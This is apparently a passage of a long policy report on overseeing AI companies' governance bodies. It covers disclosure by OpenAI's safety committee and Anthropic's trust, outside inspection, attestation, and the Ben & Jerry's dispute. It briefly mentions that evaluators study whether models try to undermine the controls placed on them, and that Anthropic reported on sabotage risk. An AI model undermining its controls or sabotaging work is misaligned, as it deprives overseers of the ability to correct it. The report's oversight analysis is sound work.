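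A proxy-style report would help most on the question of directors' independence. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so nearly all the others are independent under a narrow definition, but Not For Private Gain doubts that a majority are under a broader one. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile it on its website. Under Item 407, a listed company would have to name its independent directors and describe the kinds of ties its board had considered and accepted, so readers could judge for themselves.

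OpenAI may soon face that rule. Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reported its preliminary filing in June. But as with Anthropic's trust, the securities rules would require OpenAI to disclose more about the PBC's board than about the SSC, so paragraph 17 would still be needed after a listing.

A good report could settle much of what is uncertain in the coalition's own scorecard, which covers 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on five of them and "presumed" compliant on eight, usually because nobody had seen any sign of a breach. It rated three potentially noncompliant and one partially compliant, and could not yet judge the other three. Christiano's appointment has since resolved one of those three by giving the Foundation the second director of its own that the memorandum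 required. OpenAI could confirm or correct most of the eight presumptions in one sentence each, for example by stating whether dual directors have had their annual training.

OpenAI may not want to publish such a report voluntarily, because California has sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, so anything OpenAI publishes about what the SSC knew could become evidence. The suit may eventually reveal more than a voluntary report would, but that would again be disclosure by accident. A form with compulsory questions is most useful when a company has good reasons to stay quiet.

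### A one-page model

Like a proxy statement, the model below names people, gives meeting counts and covers the same questions every year, but it does so for the governance body instead of the board. Each line answers one of the four questions about authority.

| Line in the report | Question | What is public today |
|---|---|---|
| Each power, with the clause that grants it | On paper | Anthropic's trust agreement, but not the SSC's contract |
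| Changes to those clauses this year, including planned ones | On paper | Anthropic must report changes to its charter; OpenAI need not |
| Decisions the body can make without anyone else's consent | On paper | Unclear for one of the trust's four seats |
| Who can overrule, replace or abolish the body, and the votes they hold | Who can take it away | Known in outline at both companies |
| Each member's appointer, term, pay and business ties | Who can take it away | Names, but few details about conflicts |
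| Meetings held, and each member's attendance | What it knows | Nothing for either body |
| Safety incidents, with the date of each and the date the body heard | What it knows | General statements about one incident |
| Requests for information: made, answered in full, refused | What it knows | Kolter's testimony that the SSC makes them |
| Staff who answer only to the body, and money spent | What it knows | No sign of any such staff at the SSC |
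| Matters reviewed: approved, changed, delayed, refused | Use against resistance | Two delays, out of an unknown total |
| Each case in which management or investors objected, and the outcome | Use against resistance | Kolter's statement that the SSC met no pushback |
| Members who left, with their own account of any disagreement | Use against resistance | Cuéllar's move to Anthropic's staff |
| A statement by the members that management cannot edit | Use against resistance | The trust's commentary, if the trustees controlled its text |

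The company should answer every line, even if only with "none" or "withheld", and give a reason for anything it withholds. The totals would come from the fuller decision record, where a company keeps one. The company should also issue a notice within four business days when a body's powers change or a member leaves, so that readers don't have to wait for the next spring's report to find out.

The members of the body should sign the report alongside the chief executive. A trustee who knows that management objected to a decision would then have to sign a report that falsely said "none" or refuse to sign, and the refusal would be news. Signatures don't help when management has hidden facts from the members too. If the SSC never learned of an incident, all of its members would sign in good faith a report that omitted it, and only somebody with access to the company's internal records could discover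 the omission.

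## The case for confidential inspection by trusted outsiders

People who favor confidential inspection think it can tell the public more than a large set of published documents. An examiner with access to OpenAI's internal messages could compare the date staff noticed a problem with the date the SSC heard about it, then publish only whether the company's own report was accurate. To find side agreements, an examiner can ask for every contract, search the board's minutes for any that weren't provided, and question the people who signed them.

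Inspection also avoids some of the harm that publication can do. Anthropic makes this argument in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets outside evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions about the risks.

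The security argument for confidential inspection is stronger for models than for governance, since knowing a voting threshold wouldn't help a hacker. But a few facts relevant to a governance body's authority are sensitive, such as the revenue targets that Anthropic blacked out of its funding contract with Google. An examiner could read the targets and report whether delaying a major model by three months would probably cause the company to miss one, without disclosing any figures.

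Committee members may also stop admitting doubts or changing their minds if they expect outsiders to read what they say, and their decisions could get worse.

### Frankness at the Federal Reserve

The best evidence on this comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were erased afterwards. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect future ones to be published the same way. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said when they thought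 the meetings were private and once they expected publication.

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested part of this warning by looking at what members said in debate, because the formal votes are usually unanimous or nearly so and hide most disagreement. Members were less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman after 1993.

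Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for benefits as well as costs. They used software to sort the words spoken at 149 meetings into topics, then compared the four years before the change with the four years after it for the 19 members who served in both periods. Each meeting has a discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, and a less scripted discussion of interest rate policy. After the change, the second discussion became more like a series of prepared speeches. The average member asked 29 percent fewer questions and made 16 percent fewer statements, but spoke 30 percent more words and cited 45 percent more numbers.

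Those averages could have other causes. The economy changed over the period, and after 1993 staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings, expecting newcomers to react more strongly to publicity because they have more of a reputation to build. Relative to veterans, newcomers brought more figures and covered more topics when discussing the economy, which suggests better preparation. In the policy discussion they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which suggests conformity. Other members, Greenspan in particular, also became more likely to take up the topics newcomers raised. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain in preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity.

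The loss of dissent may also have been fairly small. When Hansen and colleagues compared all members before and after the change, the estimated likelihood of a member voicing no dissent changed by only about 1 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. But they inferred dissent from the topics members raised, so they could have missed some polite disagreement that Meade and Stasavage picked up.

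The fall in governors' dissents looks more alarming, but publication of the transcripts is unlikely to be the main cause. According to Calomiris (2020), governors cast 208 dissenting votes from 1957 to 2013, but only four of them after 1993, a fall from about 5.5 a year to one every five years. Calomiris thinks that members now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. But the regional presidents worked under the same rule and still dissented 72 times after 1993, or 3.6 times a year, compared with 4.6 before. Governors had easier ways to settle a disagreement in private, because they share a building with the chairman, who used to visit each of them before meetings to explain his views.

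None of this research shows whether interest-rate decisions became better or worse.

### What carries over to a safety committee

The gain in preparation probably carries over only in part. A regional bank president who wants to bring more figures to a meeting can ask a research department for them. The SSC has no known staff of its own, so its members would have to do the extra work themselves.

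Conformity could be a bigger problem on a safety committee than on the FOMC. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and depend on one another for reappointment, and Cuéllar's move shows that the company they oversee can also be a future employer. Bernanke, who sat on the FOMC for years under the newer rules and later chaired it, presumably has less need to prove himself. FOMC members conformed to the chairman's view, but it is harder to predict what members of a safety committee would conform to. They might worry about going on record as the person who cleared a dangerous model, and publicity would then make them more cautious.

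Another difference is that California could use a transcript of an SSC member's doubts in its case against OpenAI. A small committee can also move its real debate to a phone call much more easily than 19 people spread across the country.

However, the FOMC studies are about word-for-word transcripts, while a decision record would contain the decision, the vote and the main reasons. This difference is crucial in the model in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*. If the discussion stays secret, committee members who care about looking competent share what they know and vote on the combined evidence, even if outsiders see how each of them voted. If the discussion is public too, they stick to their first opinion, because changing it would make them look less competent. If this model is right, campaigners can ask for voting records without doing much damage, but should leave the discussion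 private.

Publishing a few months late would protect most security details, but it may do little to keep discussion frank, since the FOMC's members changed their behavior even with publication five years away. A five-year delay would also make the record nearly useless for AI, because the SSC's first decisions under its 2024 powers would not come out until late 2029.

Central banks have differed widely in how much they disclose about their meetings. In a summary of their research, Hansen, McMahon and Prat noted that the Bank of England released minutes soon after each meeting but withheld transcripts, while the European Central Bank planned to keep its minutes secret for 30 years. Both have since become more open. A safety committee could reasonably follow the Bank of England's old practice and also let an examiner read the full minutes in confidence to confirm that the published summary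 was fair.

### The inspectors who already exist

Several outsiders can already see inside OpenAI or Anthropic, but most of them look at models and safeguards.

The two attorneys general are the exception. The California Attorney General investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half before accepting the restructuring, and the memorandum provides for continued contact. Under paragraph 18, senior people from the PBC are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give 21 days' notice of a headquarters move, and also before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a weakening of the Foundation's special stock. The California Attorney General can then hire experts to review the transaction, and the Foundation must repay the reasonable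 cost.

These rights would let the state catch an attempt to remove the Foundation's powers, but they are less suited to finding out whether the SSC uses its own powers. The memorandum does not list any SSC member as an attendee at the regular meetings, though the attorney general's office could presumably ask to meet with one. A disputed release does not trigger a 21-day notice or the right to experts at the Foundation's expense. The attorney general also has no duty to tell the public what the office learns.

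Anthropic's main inspector is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In October 2026, six METR researchers received access similar to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, including company laptops and office space. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and confidential legal advice, and METR may say whether it considers a redaction justified. The legal advice category would matter in a study of governance because it would cover a lawyer's memo on what the trust may do.

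METR has shown that it will criticize Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In a separate review in March, METR (2026) read Anthropic's full report on the risk of sabotage by its models and assessed whether the stated reasons for the redactions in the public version were sound. Campaigners could ask for the same check on any governance document a company publishes with redactions.

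Readers can still have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from that assessment, a broader right than it had described three weeks earlier. METR could share its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. But it reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different view. Confidential inspection should work better for questions with clearer answers, such as whether a contract lets management appeal against an order to halt a release.

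Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR shares a building with some of those employees, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Gyges argues that METR staff would often have to step aside if they were held to the independence rules for accountants. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR's published criticism is some evidence that the ties have not silenced it, though the criticism has so far done Anthropic little harm.

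OpenAI announced its own program in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. All four are studying models, training or monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the terms fall short of the "employee-level" access that Altman promised in September.

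These limits would matter even more in an inspection of governance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a researcher says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messaging system, where staff would probably discuss a committee's order. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. The team can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

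According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the SSC will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, which gives it evidence that management does not write. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, and it will publish which of its requests OpenAI declined. If the SSC made management grant a request it had refused, outsiders might for the first time see the committee prevail over an objection.

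In September 2026, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. OpenAI presented its four embedded assessors as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord, so some of the auditors may be groups already working with the companies.

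| Inspector | Does the remit cover a body's authority? | Who pays | Who can redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general, at OpenAI | Yes, mainly changes to the Foundation's rights | The state, with some costs repaid by the Foundation | Nobody needs to, as there is no duty to publish |
| METR, at Anthropic | Possibly; published work covers models, research and safeguards | METR has long relied on donations, not company fees | Anthropic, which has no veto |
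| Four embedded assessors, at OpenAI | No | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs | OpenAI; Transluce also cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| White House auditors, at six companies | Depends on standards due by January 31, 2027 | Presumably the companies | Not yet known |

METR's remit could extend furthest. When Anthropic's chief executive first proposed embedded evaluators, he wrote that they should verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments". A promise to give the trust advance notice of certain events is arguably such a commitment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. But these groups mostly employ machine-learning researchers, and inspecting governance would also require corporate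 lawyers and auditors.

### How an attestation works

An attestation is a signed opinion by an outside examiner that a stated claim is true. The company puts the claim in writing. The examiner gathers evidence, judges the claim against public criteria, and publishes the opinion while keeping most of the evidence private. Stein-Perlman suggested, as a fallback, having an auditor give their impression of the trust agreement. An attestation goes further because the examiner tests what happens in practice as well as what a document permits.

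The most familiar large-scale example of such inspection is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Managers of a listed company must report every year on whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. One such control might be a rule that the employee who enters a payment cannot also approve it. At larger companies, the outside auditor must give a separate opinion on those controls.

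Auditors of a company's financial controls test separately whether a control is well designed and whether it works in practice, a distinction similar to the one between a governance body's formal and practical authority. They follow individual transactions from start to finish, inspect records and repeat some of the checks themselves, because the auditing standard does not let them rely on staff's answers alone. If they find even one "material weakness", meaning a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility of a serious error in the accounts going unnoticed, they must conclude that the controls are ineffective. Anthropic will probably need its first audit opinion on its financial controls in early 2028, with its second annual report, but that opinion will not cover its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

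These opinions miss a lot. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that later corrected their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weakness while the errors were happening, and the share fell over time. The sample makes the system look worse than it is, since it leaves out companies that found a weakness and fixed it before it did any damage. But the audit regulator also found problems when it inspected auditors' work. In 46 of the 309 audits it examined in 2010, or 15 percent, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on controls. (The regulator picks many of these audits because they look risky, so the overall rate was probably lower.)

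Suppose that 30 of 300 companies have a seriously flawed control, and that examiners catch a third of the flaws and raise no false alarms. Ten companies receive a bad opinion and 290 a clean one, but 20 of the clean opinions are wrong. A clean opinion should therefore lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 10 percent to about 7 percent. A bad opinion would be far more informative, and the prospect of one may lead companies to fix problems before the examiner arrives.

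One difficulty is that a company pays its own auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley has the audit committee hire and supervise the auditor, so that executives cannot dismiss an auditor who finds fault. A safety committee could not do the same for an examiner checking the committee's own power, because its members would also like to look powerful. Someone else, such as the attorney general, could choose the examiner while the company paid.

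### Testing the claim "this committee can halt a release"

The invented model Heron 3, which a committee delayed by 24 days, can serve as a test case. An examiner might proceed as follows:

1. Make the claim precise. "Halt" could mean a request, and "release" could exclude early access for favored customers. A better version is that a majority of the committee can stop any new model from reaching anyone outside the company, without anyone else's consent, until the committee lifts the order.
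2. Read every document that grants or limits the power. At OpenAI these would include the SSC's unpublished contract and the 2024 resolution. The examiner looks for exceptions, appeals, time limits and ways to end the agreement, and gets a signed statement from management that nothing is missing.
3. Find out who can physically launch a model. If three engineers can do it without any record of the committee's approval, the power depends on those engineers hearing about an order and obeying it.
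4. Check past launches. The examiner takes the list from the release system and public announcements, since the committee's own files would omit any launch that management never referred to it. Each launch should have an approval that predates it.
5. Trace one delay from start to finish. For Heron 3, the examiner confirms the order of March 15, reads management's objection of March 17 and checks that the retraining and repeated tests took place before April 9. Messages from early March would show whether management was already planning to launch late for some other reason, such as a shortage of chips.
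6. Run a drill. The chair orders a halt to a dummy release a few hours before its scheduled time, and only the chair and the examiner know that it is a test. The examiner records how long the order takes to reach the engineers, whether the launch stops and whether anyone asks an executive for permission to ignore it.

The examiner should check every launch if there are only a few dozen, because a sample can miss many that lack approval. If 25 launches picked at random from a very large number all have approvals, up to 11 percent of the rest could still lack one, at the 95 percent confidence level.

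The trace is the step most likely to reveal something that no document would. Suppose the access logs show that two large customers were using Heron 3 from March 20, almost three weeks before the committee cleared it. Management may have believed that a private preview was not a release, and the published decision record would still show a 24-day delay. But the examiner would have to report that the claim, as worded in the first step, was false.

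The drill is a weak test because nobody loses anything when a dummy release is stopped. It can reveal a broken procedure, such as an order that sits unread in an inbox over a weekend, but not what staff would do if a halt threatened their shares or the company's funding. OpenAI's directors would have passed a similar test in October 2023. An examiner could learn somewhat more by looking for a past halt that was expensive and that management had opposed in writing. If there has never been one, the opinion should state plainly that the power exists and the procedure works, but that nobody has yet used the power at serious cost to the company.

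The published opinion should also include the exact claim and list both the documents the examiner read and anything the company refused to provide. It should expire after a year, or sooner if the contract or the release system changes.

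## The case that disclosure without enforcement is too weak

Suppose an examiner reports that customers were using Heron 3 while the committee's halt was supposedly in force. The company would not have to change its procedures, and the report would give nobody outside the company the power to force a change. Skeptics of disclosure expect this to be the usual outcome, because a company can publish an accurate account of a weak governance body and carry on as before.

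Anthropic's share sale fits this argument fairly well. The filing showed that others could override the trust and that the founders would have 50.1 percent of the general vote. The sale went ahead a few weeks later with that structure in place. Disclosure may even have protected the company, since an investor who could have read about the override before buying will struggle to claim that Anthropic hid it.

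Skeptics also worry that a campaign that asks for documents gives up a chance to win a binding constraint. California and Delaware could extract commitments from OpenAI in 2025 because the company wanted to restructure without a fight, and chances like that are rare. Suppose campaigners value a binding constraint at 100 and disclosure alone at 10. Demanding the constraint has a 20 percent chance of success, so it is worth 20. Demanding disclosure has an 80 percent chance of success and, if it succeeds, leaves a chance *p* of winning the constraint later, so it is worth 0.8 × (10 + 100*p*). Demanding the constraint is therefore the better choice if *p* is below 15 percent.

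The disagreement is mostly about *p*. Skeptics think a win on disclosure lowers *p*, because the company can point to its openness and supporters turn to other issues. Campaigners for disclosure think that publishing a weak structure raises *p* by giving people something specific to object to. Nobody has measured *p* for AI companies. The restructuring agreements are some evidence that campaigners don't always have to choose between disclosure and enforcement, since the attorneys general obtained both an annual public report and a committee that can halt releases.

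### Structures that exist for show

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offered a general reason to expect weak structures to survive. Organizations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. Following those structures strictly could interfere with the work, so organizations "decouple" the two by keeping the structure but departing from it in daily practice. They also avoid close inspection and evaluation, which would expose the gap.

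An AI company's safety committee could have respected members and a well-written charter but little effect on launches, even if its members and the company's managers all sincerely believed that it mattered. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, quote two other legal scholars, Ronit Levine-Schnur and Moran Ofir, who call the influence of public-interest directors at such companies "largely symbolic" because these directors typically lack stockholder backing or financial leverage.

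James Westphal and Edward Zajac found good evidence of decoupling in executive pay at large American companies. Many companies announced plans to tie executives' long-term pay to results for stockholders, then made little or no use of them. Their share prices tended to rise on the announcement anyway. Publishing the text of a plan would not have helped investors much, but a record of what executives received would have. The finding therefore counts more against relying on founding documents than against relying on decision records.

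### Who uses the information

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the broadest attack on disclosure in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). For a disclosure rule to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, the company must present it clearly, and readers must notice it, understand it and act on it sensibly. If each of those five steps independently succeeded 70 percent of the time, the rule would work only 17 percent of the time. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that lawmakers keep choosing disclosure because it looks like action, costs governments little and offends few people, and that it can crowd out better remedies.

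Most of their examples involve ordinary people facing long forms, such as mortgage papers, medical consent forms and privacy policies. Hardly anyone reads these, and a study of people shopping for software online found that only one or two in a thousand opened the license agreement. But governance documents need very few readers. A handful of people worked out most of what the public knew about Anthropic's charter. Disclosure is weakest at the last step, acting on the information, because even a person who understands the trust agreement perfectly can't vote for a trustee.

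Disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Advisers who had to reveal this conflict of interest inflated their advice further, and the guessers did not discount it enough. Managers who have openly described an override might also feel freer to use it, although estimating the value of coins is very different from running a company.

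Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil gave a more hopeful account in *Full Disclosure* (2007), after comparing many transparency policies. They found that disclosure changes conduct when it completes a cycle. People receive the information while they are making a decision, the information changes what they decide, and the discloser notices and responds. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have posted a hygiene grade where customers can see it before they sit down. A restaurant with a C can lose business that evening, and hygiene scores rose after the grades appeared. (Early research also credited the grades with a fall in food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and colleagues later traced that result to an unrelated salmonella outbreak.)

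Employees are probably the most important users of the information AI companies disclose. They decide whether to join or stay, and management notices quickly when they threaten to leave, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Business customers and governments can take their contracts elsewhere, but the general public can do much less, except through politicians. A demand for disclosure is therefore stronger if campaigners can name who will use the information, for which decision, and how that decision would affect the company. For example, a researcher choosing between job offers could use a list of overruled safety decisions, but might not be able to use a 60-page trust agreement until somebody summarizes it.

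### Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the two companies wrote the powers of an independent board into the *Agreement and Plan of Merger* (2000), which has been publicly available ever since. That agreement contains most of what campaigners now ask AI companies to publish.

Independent directors filled nine of the board's eleven seats and chose their own successors. According to Fried and Reiter, the board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it could block the chief executive from using the trademark in ways that harmed the brand. Unilever controlled finance, operations and the choice of chief executive. It also promised not to remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked in writing.

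For about twenty years the arrangement more or less worked. The two sides kept their disputes private, and the board seems to have won some of them. The board says its objections stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008.

Unilever and the board then fought over sales in Israeli settlements, and Unilever overrode the board in 2022. The directors sued, and in a settlement that December Unilever again promised in writing to respect the board's authority. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed jointly with the independent directors, alleges that Unilever has since blocked four statements about Gaza and a post that mentioned Donald Trump, and pushed out a chief executive who had cooperated with the board. *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel,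 2026) reports that Unilever denies censoring the company and says the chief executive resigned voluntarily.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. According to the brief, Magnum had told investors that Ben & Jerry's governance "will not change as a result of the Demerger". Within days it adopted a code of conduct for directors and a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. The limit disqualified three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January six of the eight board members had gone, leaving two with links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

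Magnum argues that it changed the bylaws lawfully and that the new bylaws made the directors ineligible. The directors answer that this amounted to removing them. They point out that the merger agreement contains no term limit, and that most of the directors Magnum displaced had served less than nine years. An outsider who read the agreement in 2025 would have found a plain ban on removing directors unless their colleagues requested it, and would probably have thought the directors were safe from removal.

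In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) quotes the ruling that the board's powers are "outlined exhaustively" and do not include a right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, so the court has not yet decided whether Magnum broke its promise. Two claims over missed payments also survive.

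Magnum acted before there was an answer. Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace its charitable foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that the co-founder Ben Cohen considers the appointments improper, while the company says the merger agreement requires them. In September Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of abusive conduct and of breaching her duties to the company, and her lawyer called this a campaign of intimidation (*Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, Claims Journal, 2026).

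The board had authority over the social mission but, in the judge's reading of the case, no right to sue on the company's behalf when the owner ignored that authority. A list of the board's powers would not reveal this gap. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review commentary, argues that a parent should owe duties similar to a trustee's towards a mission-driven company it wholly owns. Without duties of that kind, enforcement is left largely to the owner itself.

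The same check applies to AI companies' documents. The SSC is a committee, so if OpenAI's PBC ignored its order to halt a release, the Foundation would presumably have to sue. Most of the directors who would authorize the suit also sit on the PBC's board. Anthropic's trust has one advantage, because its agreement names parties who can enforce it, although the company itself is one of them. The Foundation and the trust also hold special stock that lets them elect directors, and neither company is owned by a single parent such as Unilever.

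Fried and Reiter draw nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. They think the board did too much. By their account, the dispute cost Unilever's investors billions of dollars and left the board with the opposite of what it wanted. They also doubt that the board was acting within its powers, since its historical mission didn't include the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and the company's articles call that mission "nonpartisan". (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.)

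If they are right, giving the board stronger legal powers might have made the damage worse. That matters for deciding how much power such a body should have, but it doesn't answer the skeptics, because the board's powers were public and the parties still spent years fighting over what they meant. "Social mission" was vague enough for both sides to claim it, and OpenAI's "safety and security issues" may be too.

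### Eight commitments that outsiders could only presume

OpenAI's restructuring agreements are binding and mostly public, so they are a good test of how much outsiders can check. In its September 2026 scorecard, Not For Private Gain rated eight of the 20 commitments only "presumed compliant", with little or no positive evidence for any of the eight.

| Commitment rated "presumed compliant" | Evidence available | What would settle it |
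|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and the public | No announced change | An account of how they handle conflicts |
| Charitable assets stay in California | No sign that they have moved | A statement of where they are |
| The PBC gets the Foundation's written approval for major changes | No sign of a change without approval | The approvals themselves |
| The SSC has a contractual approval right | The committee exists | The contract |
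| The SSC's chair can observe the PBC's board meetings | Kolter still has the job | An attendance list |
| Leaders meet regularly with the attorneys general | None | The dates |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of certain changes | No known change that needed notice | A log of notices, even an empty one |
| Directors on both boards have yearly training | None | One sentence from OpenAI |

Anyone can confirm four of the coalition's five "compliant" ratings from public information. OpenAI is still based in San Francisco, its Charter is on its website, it has not announced a new mission, and the Foundation still holds its special stock. The fifth rests on Kolter's testimony. So the coalition could verify commitments mainly where compliance was easy to see. It made only a presumption about the SSC's approval right, which matters far more than the location of the headquarters.

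All eight presumptions may be correct. The attorneys general already know whether the meetings happened and whether any notices arrived, and could confirm both in a short letter. If the answers were bad, the coalition could only write another report, but the attorneys general could do more. They are more likely to act on a breach if somebody has found one, though getting the information needed to find it also depends on enforcement.

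### Who could compel or punish

Attorneys general have the broadest powers over OpenAI. They can sue a charity that neglects its purpose, and California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows that they are willing to go to court. But an attorney general chooses which cases to bring and may have more urgent ones. In California, a private group needs permission to sue in the attorney general's name. The agreements could also change. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify them. Anthropic was never a charity, so its trust has no comparable public supervisor.

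Securities-fraud law punishes companies for misleading investors about something important. In 2022, after two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the plane's safety. It neither admitted nor denied the charges. An AI company that falsely told investors its committee could stop any release might face a similar case. People who bought shares in Anthropic's offering have an easier case to prove if its registration statement contained a material falsehood, because they don't have to show that the company intended to deceive them.

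Vague statements carry much less legal risk for a company than specific ones. Google put its motto "Don't be evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but ABC News notes that the words were not legally binding. Silence is fairly safe too. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that leaving out required information does not violate the main antifraud rule unless the omission makes some other statement misleading. One of the better replies to the skeptics is that a demand for precise disclosure can create the liability they want. A plaintiff could prove false a claim that "the committee halted two releases and management complied both times," but "we take oversight seriously" is too vague to disprove.

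Securities law protects investors' money. If a company ignored its safety committee and launched on time, its share price might well go up, and investors would have no loss to sue over.

Stockholders of a PBC can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, but Delaware requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Not For Private Gain put the value of the Foundation's roughly 26 percent stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion, so 2 percent would be about $15 billion. Until OpenAI lists its shares, only a few very large investors could bring such a case. Anthropic is already listed, so a moderately wealthy group of stockholders could sue its directors.

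A lawsuit would be hard to win at either company. Directors satisfy the duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and don't choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. People harmed by AI can't sue under this law unless they own enough stock.

Stockholders' right to inspect company records has limits too. A stockholder investigating wrongdoing must show a credible basis for suspecting it, and the company can insist on confidentiality. Inspection is still useful because the documents often appear later in a complaint, as they did at Boeing. But the right covers the corporation's records, while the most interesting minutes may belong to Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation.

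California's AI safety law, SB 53, comes closest to enforcing safety promises directly. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers their internal governance, and forbids them from making materially false statements about their compliance. But only the attorney general can seek penalties, and these are capped at $1 million per violation, which is small for a company like OpenAI, whose contract with Cerebras is worth $20 billion.

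The law may also have encouraged OpenAI to promise less. OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework, its main policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain compared the two:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches "critical" capability | OpenAI stops further development in certain areas | No such commitment |
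| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Internal Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging risks and safeguards | No such assignment |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

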